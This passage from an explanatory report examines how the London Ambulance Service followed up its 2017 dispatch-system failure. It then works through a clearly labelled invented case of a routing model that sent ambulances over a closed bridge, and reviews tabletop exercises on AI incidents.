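| Plan regular maintenance | Complete | The service had agreed a schedule |
| Review future needs every year | Complete | The service had scheduled a review |
| Make the role of "runners" clear in a computer failure | Complete | Managers had told staff, but the written procedure still needed updating |
| Install recent software fixes | Overdue, but counted as in progress | An attempt in April had failed |
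| Look into other systems to use when the main one fails | In progress | The service and Northrop Grumman were developing options |

Switching off the bin is a strong remedy, and anyone with access to the database can confirm in a minute that it has been done. A maintenance schedule is weaker because it works only if people keep following it, and the service had just gone 20 months without maintenance. Somebody would have to check the engineers' records a year later to see whether the schedule had been kept.

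Three of the 55 recommendations had been replaced by others on the same list. The detailed tables mark 25 as complete, compared with 23 in the totals, and one of those 25 was still awaiting sign-off.

The chief information officer owned or shared 25 of the recommendations, and 19 of those had high priority. The service had created a full-time post for this role only after the outage. Naming an owner helps less when one person is responsible for nearly half the list. Giving most items the highest priority also makes it hard to tell which to do first.

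Many of the recommendations were to review, explore or investigate something. Such recommendations are easy to complete without making patients any safer. A separate system that could take over from CommandPoint might have been the most valuable remedy, but the recommendation was only to investigate the options.

Hardly any of the 55 recommendations specified what result would show success. One possible test was whether the service went a full year without an unplanned outage. It had recorded ten between December 2013 and November 2016, or about one every three and a half months. If outages came at random and nothing had improved, the chance of a clear year would be only about 3 percent. The real chance would be somewhat higher because outages tend to cluster (two of the ten fell on the same day), but a clear year would still have been decent evidence that the remedies worked.

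That test needs good records, but the service's list of the ten outages is inconsistent and incomplete. In half of the rows, the stated duration differs from the gap between the two times beside it, by anything from a minute to an hour. The times show when NHS England heard of each outage and its end, so the durations may come from a different log. The list also gives no causes. Two of the outages came in June and November 2016, when the Recycle Bin had been filling for a year or more, and an investigator would want to know whether either was an early sign of the same fault.

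### The April upgrade

On the night of 26 April 2017, the service went back to paper so that engineers could install the outstanding fixes. Their checks showed that the updates had not fully worked. They restored the previous version, and staff stayed on paper until 13:30 the next day.

A review with Northrop Grumman found that nobody had tested the changes adequately, and that they were incompatible with London's version of the software. The service's chief executive, Garrett Emmerson, said in June that the New Year fault "cannot now happen again". He was almost certainly right, because the Recycle Bin had been switched off. But an upgrade had caused that fault, and the service had now attempted another upgrade without enough testing.

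Patients fared much better this time. The service reported no diverted calls and no measurable delays, even though staff worked on paper well into the day. London averages about 240 calls an hour outside the small hours, compared with about 500 an hour after midnight on New Year's Day, so the limit of the paper system must lie between the two. The service could find that limit safely in a training room by giving staff invented calls at an increasing rate until they fell behind.

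The reviewers disagreed somewhat about how often staff should practise with planned shutdowns. The technical analysis recommended an average of two and a half a year, so that each of the five shifts would have one every two years, and called the existing aim of five a year generally unsustainable. NHS England's reviewers wanted planned shutdowns to be part of preparing for New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival. The service said it would put all five shifts through an exercise in 2017. That seems better, since people forget a lot in two years and a shutdown on a quiet night carries little risk.

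### Could a recommendation in 1993 have prevented this?

The failure resembles the crash of 4 November 1992, when leftover code slowly used up a server's memory. In both cases, a software change consumed something the system needed, and nobody noticed until it ran out.

The 1993 inquiry recommended that any future dispatch system have "fully tested levels of back-up" and that the service hire an IT director with direct access to its board. Whatever the service did about the IT director in the 1990s, reviewers in 2017 again found that the board did too little to oversee IT, and the service again appointed a senior IT manager. This time the chief executive represented IT on the board, supported by the chief information officer.

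Neither recommendation would have dealt with the Recycle Bin, which the inquiry team could not have named because Oracle added it about ten years later. The team would have needed a rule that applied to any software the service might buy. Such a rule might have read, "A named director will check every week that the dispatch system has enough memory, storage and processing capacity for the busiest night of the year, and will tell the board if any of these is shrinking." Another rule could have required engineers to run each new version for several weeks under the busiest night's load before the service used it for real calls.

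A daily check of free memory might have caught the 1992 fault. In 2017, a check of processor use on a quiet day might have looked fine, because the fault became critical only when calls surged. To catch it, engineers would have had to test the system at New Year call volumes or notice that the bin kept growing. The 2017 technical analysis recommended detailed monitoring of all system resources, which comes close to the rule that was missing.

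Someone would also have had to keep enforcing the rule for 24 years. By 2017 the regional health authority that commissioned the inquiry no longer existed, and the service had replaced its dispatch software twice. A recommendation addressed to a project lapses when the project ends, so to last longer it has to be written into something that stays in force after the software is replaced, such as the terms of every new contract or the board's yearly programme.

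After the inquiry, the London Ambulance Service did much of what it was told. *The Turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch System* (Fitzgerald and Russo, 2005) describes how the service built a replacement itself and introduced it in stages. The 2017 failure involved Northrop Grumman's software, which had nothing to do with the programs of 1992, so it would be unfair to treat it as proof that the service had ignored the inquiry. It is fairer to use the comparison to judge the service's habits, such as testing changes, watching for slow decline and telling the board about known risks.

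The London Ambulance Service's dispatch system crashed nine times in two weeks in 2006 after an upgrade, according to Digital Health's *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD*. In June 2011, the first launch of a new system, CommandPoint, went so badly that the control room went back to paper until engineers could restart the old one. Before the second launch, the service ran three live tests with real emergency calls, according to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012). So the service learned quickly from the failed launch, perhaps because the same project had to try again within nine months.

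London's ambulance service improved most in its paper fallback. On the first morning of the 1992 failure, staff had no paper backup. When the computer failed for almost two hours on a Saturday night in 2009, the service called its paper process "tried and tested" (Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009)). It denied newspaper claims that up to 25 patients had waited as long as an hour. By 2017 staff were regularly trained to work on paper, and they had done so in five planned shutdowns in 2014 and 2015.

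It is less certain how well rehearsed the staff were on the night. The head of quality assurance told Bede's inquest that practice runs were frequent, but BBC News reports that reviewers found little evidence of a full-scale simulation for nearly two years. Both could be true if staff practised in small groups. The two outages of 2016 gave some staff real practice, though neither came at a time as busy as New Year.

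### Who checks, and with what data

In September 2022 London replaced CommandPoint with a system called Cleric. London Ambulance Service's *Meeting in Public of the Board of Directors* (2022) records that the move led staff to examine the service's data more closely and that they found errors in its response times. The consultancy Verita investigated and concluded, according to Patient Safety Learning (2023), that a contractor's programming error affecting the most urgent calls had gone unnoticed, and that the events of August 2020 were an avoidable failure of governance and process.

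For about two years, anyone who used those figures to judge whether a remedy had made ambulances faster could have reached the wrong conclusion. An investigator who sets a test for a remedy should also say how to check the data it uses. In this case, someone could have compared a random sample of recorded arrival times with the vehicles' location data.

HTN's *London Ambulance Service updates digital programmes and priorities for 2025/26* describes a programme meant to reduce internal critical incidents by 30 percent by April 2026. Unlike most of the 2017 recommendations, this target has a number and a date. But managers could meet it by classing fewer failures as critical, so the service should define "critical" in advance and also publish the total number of failures.

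Outside pressure can help. If a coroner in England or Wales believes that other people could die in the same way, the coroner must report this to an organisation that can act. In a recent London case, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Dorothy Hoyberg* (2026), the recipient had 56 days to set out its actions with a timetable or explain why it would take none. Godfrey explains in *Susan Dear* that the choice of remedy is up to the recipient, which usually knows its own systems better than the coroner does but may prefer a cheap remedy.

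Nobody is responsible for checking whether recipients of coroners' reports reply and then do what they promised, according to Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS Ambulance Trusts* (2024). It counted 217 such reports to ambulance services in just over 11 years, about 26 of them to the London service. In 2020 that service was looking into alternative defibrillators after two coroners' reports about problems with its existing ones (Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from coroners’ reports could prevent deaths* (2020)).

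Without waiting for a second warning, an ambulance service can ask someone outside the responsible department to re-examine every "complete" recommendation after a year, and again whenever the service changes its software or supplier. That person should ask to see direct evidence that the recommendation is being followed, such as last month's maintenance record or a shift working on paper, and reopen the recommendation if nobody can produce it.

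## A worked investigation of an invented ambulance-routing failure

Everything in the following case is invented, including the city, people and numbers. The case covers events from the first missed warning to the final recommendations, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

A river divides the city, and the city's ambulance service takes 600 emergency calls a day. For each call, a learned model predicts how long each free ambulance would take to arrive and proposes the quickest one, with a route. A dispatcher accepts or rejects the proposal. The model receives road closures through a data feed from the city's roads department.

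| Time | What happened (invented) |
|---|---|
| 01:40 | A password expires, and the closure feed stops. |
| 08:00 | A barge hits the main bridge, and police close it. |
| 08:10 | A dispatcher accepts the first route over the closed bridge. |
| 08:17 | The crew report the closure by radio. |
| 08:17 to 17:00 | Ten more crews report it. |
| 17:00 | A dispatcher who had to drive round the closed bridge on her way to work notices a route across it. Her supervisor takes the model out of use. |

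When the code that prepares the model's data finds no entry for a road, it records the road as "open". The model therefore proposes an ambulance from across the river for 30 calls during the nine hours. For simplicity, all 30 have the same times. The model forecasts a 7-minute journey, but the crew drive to the bridge, turn back, cross somewhere else and arrive after 13 minutes. An ambulance on the patient's side of the river could have arrived in 9 minutes.

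### Why nobody noticed for nine hours

Managers at this service watch the average arrival time for the whole day. The 30 late ambulances raise it by 30 × 6 / 600 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds.

Whether a rise of 18 seconds stands out depends on how much the average normally varies. If individual call times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the average of 600 calls has a standard error of 5 / √600 minutes, or about 12 seconds. The rise is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large on about one ordinary day in 14. Real averages vary more, because rain or a traffic jam slows many ambulances at once, so the managers would have even less reason to worry.

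For the 30 calls alone, the standard error is 5 / √30, or about 0.9 minutes, so the 6-minute rise is about 6.6 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. But the investigators can pick out those 30 calls only because they already know about the bridge. A fair test uses groups that the service could have chosen beforehand. Suppose the district across the river has 100 calls a day, including all 30 late ones. Its average rises by 1.8 minutes, or 3.6 standard errors. An alarm for that district would probably have sounded, though not until the end of the day.

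The service could do better if it grouped journeys by the bridge they are due to cross and compared their arrival times with the forecasts every hour. The affected calls come about 18 minutes apart, and after seven of them the difference passes 3 standard errors. The service would find the problem at the 11:00 check, when dispatchers have sent about ten of the 30 ambulances. With 720 checks a month, there would also be roughly one false alarm a month for each bridge by chance.

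The dispatchers had less to go on than it seems in hindsight. Their screens showed one ambulance as 7 minutes away and another as 9, so accepting the first was sensible. The four dispatchers on duty each heard only two or three of the 11 radio reports made over nine hours, so a crew saying that the bridge was shut sounded like a minor problem that the crew had already dealt with.

### How much harm the model did

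The patients waited 6 minutes longer than the model had forecast. The bridge closure accounts for 2 of those minutes, because with the bridge closed the best available ambulance would have taken 9 minutes instead of the forecast 7. The model's choice of ambulance added the other 4. Over 30 calls, the model's choices added 120 patient-minutes of waiting.

The investigators reach this total by assuming that the better ambulance was free every time, but two calls ten minutes apart might both have needed the same one. When they simulate the whole day with the correct choices, the total is still about 120.

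Two of the 30 patients were in cardiac arrest. One survived and the other died. Studies of cardiac arrest differ on how much each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival, so the investigators assume 2 percentage points and then try 1 and 5 as well.

| Assumed loss of survival per minute | Expected deaths from the delay (2 patients × 4 minutes) |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.08 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.16 |
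| 5 percentage points | 0.40 |

An expected figure of 0.16 deaths means that if the same failure happened on many days, each with two such patients, it would cause about one death every six days. The figure describes the danger of the failure before anyone knows what happened to the patients. The service therefore can't round it down and announce that the delay killed nobody, and a newspaper can't use it to claim that the software killed the patient who died.

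The dead man's family will ask whether he would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner. Suppose that patients like him have a 20 percent chance of survival when the ambulance takes 9 minutes, and therefore 12 percent when it takes 13. Out of 100 such patients, 12 would survive either way, 80 would die either way, and 8 would die only because of the delay. He is one of the 88 who die, so the chance that he died because of the delay is 8 in 88, or about 9 percent. The lower and higher assumptions give about 5 and 20 percent. He probably would have died anyway, but the calculation can't show whether he was one of the 8.

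The formula gives the same 8 points regardless of when his heart stopped, so his own records may help more than a better average. If he was still talking to the call-taker 11 minutes into the call, a crew that arrived after 9 minutes would have been beside him with a defibrillator when his heart stopped, and his chances would have been far better than the formula assumes. If he had collapsed an hour before anyone found him, the 4 minutes made almost no difference.

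### Why the model chose the wrong ambulances

The investigators first need the raw log of the feed, which shows that the last message arrived at 01:40. In the data prepared for the model, the bridge appears as "open", just as it would if the roads department had reported it open, so someone who had saved only these data would probably blame the roads department.

They then use the saved copy of the model to replay the 30 decisions three times, with every ambulance where it was at the time of each decision.

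1. With the original data, the model makes the same 30 choices. This shows that the investigators have the right version of the model and the right inputs.
2. With the bridge marked as closed and everything else unchanged, the model proposes an ambulance on the patient's side of the river in all 30 cases.
3. With the feed still missing, but with the code changed to count any bridge without data as closed, the model again makes 30 good choices.

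The third replay covers only a day on which the bridge was closed, so it doesn't show that sending the nearer ambulance is best whenever the feed fails. On most days when the feed fails, the bridge is open, and sending the nearer ambulance makes the patient wait 9 minutes instead of 7. If the bridge is closed, sending the ambulance from across the river makes the patient wait 4 minutes longer than sending the nearer one. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is closed when the feed fails, sending the nearer ambulance gives the shorter average wait only if 4*p* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above one third.

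Bridges close far less often than that, so the programmers chose reasonably when they made "open" the default, and changing it would make patients wait longer on average. Using the last known status would not have helped either, because the bridge was open when the feed stopped. The first crew's radio report should have changed the model's choice, because it showed that the bridge was almost certainly closed.

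The replays can't show why that report led to no changes, so the investigators draw the control structure, as in the CAST method. Each row below describes one arrow in their diagram.

| From | To | What should pass | What happened (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads department | Routing model | Road closures | Nothing arrived after 01:40 |
| Routing model | Dispatcher | Ambulance, route and forecast | They arrived, but the screen did not show how old the closure data were |
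| Dispatcher | Crew | The instruction to go | It arrived |
| Crew | Dispatcher | Problems on the road | Eleven crews reported the closure |
| Dispatcher | Routing model | Corrections to the map | The software had no way to enter one |
| Control room | Managers | Signs of unusual delay | They got a daily average the next morning |

The main problem was that people and software were both choosing routes, but only the people knew the bridge was closed. If the first dispatcher had been able to mark it as closed within five minutes of the radio report, the model would have chosen a bad route once instead of 30 times, and patients would have lost a total of 4 minutes instead of 120.

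The gap also makes it unfair to blame the failure simply on human error. Dispatchers heard the 11 warnings but had nowhere to record them. They could have rejected each later proposal by hand, but only if they remembered the bridge every time and noticed that the route crossed it, when the screen showed mainly the ambulance's number and a forecast.

### Three findings and three recommendations

While the investigators work, somebody else checks whether the law sets a deadline for reporting the incident. The final account of the invented case has three findings:

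1. The routing model proposed ambulances from across the river for 30 calls because it had no data on the closed bridge and counted it as open. When investigators replayed the decisions with the closure restored, all 30 proposals changed.
2. Eleven crews reported the closure, the first at 08:17. Dispatchers could not enter it into the model, and their screens did not show that the closure data had stopped at 01:40.
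3. The 30 patients each waited about 4 minutes longer than necessary. One patient in cardiac arrest died. He would probably have died without the delay, but the evidence does not establish this.

The first finding is nearly certain, because anyone with the saved files can repeat the replay. The third depends on assumptions about survival, so the account lists those assumptions beside the result.

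The account then makes three recommendations:

1. By 1 February, the software supplier will display the age of the closure data on every dispatcher's screen and add an alarm that sounds when they are more than ten minutes old. To test this, the head of IT will disconnect the feed for half an hour once a month for six months, without telling the shift, after checking that the roads department expects no closures. The remedy passes if someone phones the roads department for a list of closures within 15 minutes every time.
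2. By 1 March, the supplier will let dispatchers mark a road as closed for all later proposals. The mark will lapse after two hours unless somebody renews it, because a forgotten one would send ambulances the long way round. Each month a supervisor will listen to a sample of radio recordings. The remedy passes if dispatchers entered at least 95 percent of the closures that crews reported within five minutes.
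3. By 1 April, the head of performance will set up the hourly comparison of arrival times with forecasts for each bridge. The remedy passes if the alarm sounds by 11:00 when engineers run it on the data from the day of the failure, and gives no more than two false alarms a month per bridge on the rest of the year's data.

The first alarm would have sounded at 01:50, more than six hours before the barge hit the bridge, but it detects only a stopped feed. If the feed kept running but the roads department forgot to enter a closure, the data would look fresh, and the service would depend on its crews' reports or the hourly comparison to catch the omission.

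### What invented cases are good for

An ambulance service could use a case like this to rehearse by giving a group of dispatchers and managers the 08:17 radio report, asking what they would do, and then telling them about the next crew.

Hanschke, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Data Ethics Emergency Drill*, tried this kind of rehearsal with data scientists at two British companies, one with a team of more than 50 and the other with a team of three. For each drill, the researchers and a few team members wrote a fictional emergency about the team's own software. Other members then joined an online meeting, where they played themselves and received messages about the worsening problem. One participant knew the plot and could fill in missing details.

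The real scenarios are confidential, but the researchers published an invented example. In it, immigrants complain about a company's speech recognition system. The team learns that the training data included no speakers like these immigrants, and then the chief executive wants a public reply to a critic on Twitter. An emergency call centre that transcribes calls automatically could use almost the same scenario.

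Sixteen people took part in three drills. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 5.75 for realism and 6.1 for useful discussion. They suggested more monitoring and better checks before release. They also found questions they couldn't answer, such as how to measure fairness and which problems were the technical staff's responsibility.

Nine to 15 months later, a colleague from outside the project interviewed seven participants. One team had since faced a real customer request that clashed with its values, similar to the problem in its drill. A team member said the drill had helped them handle it as an organisation, so that the decision didn't rest on one person. Three of the seven would have liked a more continuous discussion, and some seemed unaware of the list of actions from their drill. A service that runs an exercise should therefore give each action an owner, just as it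 would after a real incident.

These results are encouraging but weak. The participants were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and the study had no comparison group, so Hanschke and colleagues could not rule out that the teams would have improved anyway. Three of the five researchers worked for the insurer LV=, which sponsored the lead researcher's studentship, but those three did not analyse the data. The researchers also prepared the material for every drill, so it isn't clear how well a team would manage alone.

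Some technical participants wanted to examine the data mentioned in the scenario, but it did not exist. The researchers worried that analysing data would distract people from the ethical questions. For a routing failure, inventing a day of realistic logs would be worth the effort, because staff can't practise a replay without them.

Governments hold similar rehearsals, called tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a fictional crisis while a facilitator reveals new developments. *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide from Australia's National AI Centre, sets out one-hour exercises for three to five people. Its three scenarios are about a chatbot, a recruitment tool and a grant application. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. In the bridge case, someone might say, "We'd ring the roads department." The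 facilitator could then ask who would ring, on what number, and whether anybody answers it at two in the morning.

The Australian guide also tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works. That lets people without technical knowledge take part, but a group that followed this advice might never discover that its software counts missing data as "open". An ambulance service would need to invite an engineer and let them explain how the software works.

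Exercises at higher levels of government have exposed similar gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to a scenario in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

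A rehearsal can test a plan before it is final. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has held two exercises on security incidents involving AI. CISA says the first took four hours and involved more than 50 experts. In the second, it tested a draft of its playbook for such incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). Running the same scenario with several groups also helps, because a gap that appears every time is more likely to come from the plan than from one group's habits. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario about a national AI crisis.

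*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) describes the exercise closest to ambulance dispatch, held in Fairfax County, Virginia, in January 2025. The exercise dealt with people using AI to disrupt emergency services, not with faulty dispatch software. Reddish (2025) gives an example of such a threat in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*. A caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a station officer and orders a crew across town for training, so that the crew is out of position when a real fire breaks out. A fire department can guard against this by calling the officer back, and a department with no rule requiring that can discover the gap by working through a single imagined call.

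The same exercise shows how an invented case can mislead. In a survey beforehand, 87 percent of emergency responders were at most slightly concerned about AI disrupting their work. Reddish reports that by the end, the great majority of participants were much more concerned and thought such disruption could happen within six months. He worked for the organiser, which campaigns for AI regulation and had opened the event with presentations on AI's growing abilities. The participants' change of mind is evidence that the event was persuasive. It can't show how often such attacks happen, though the participants may have been right to worry.

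Made-up figures have the same limit. Princeton University's *Public Sector Data Analytics*, a teaching case clearly labelled as fictional, follows a city that secretly adopts a system to predict who will be involved in crime. Violent crime falls a little and then rises again. Students can usefully debate whether the mayor should have told the public, but they can't learn from the crime figures whether such systems work, because the writers chose the figures.

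The stopped feed in the bridge case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how common stopped feeds are. A service that has just rehearsed this failure may spend its money on feed alarms even if radio black spots or wrong road speeds delay far more of its patients. The case is also much tidier than a real one. The logs are complete, the saved model reproduces every decision, and one correction changes all 30. Investigators trained only on such cases might expect a replay to fully explain every failure.

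A service can make its rehearsals harder by hiding the cause of the failure. One engineer plants a fault in a training copy of the dispatch system, and colleagues try to identify it from the logs. If the engineer plants ten different faults over a year and the colleagues find six, the service knows of four that its records and alarms probably wouldn't reveal. It still has to count faults in real calls to learn how often any of the ten occurs.
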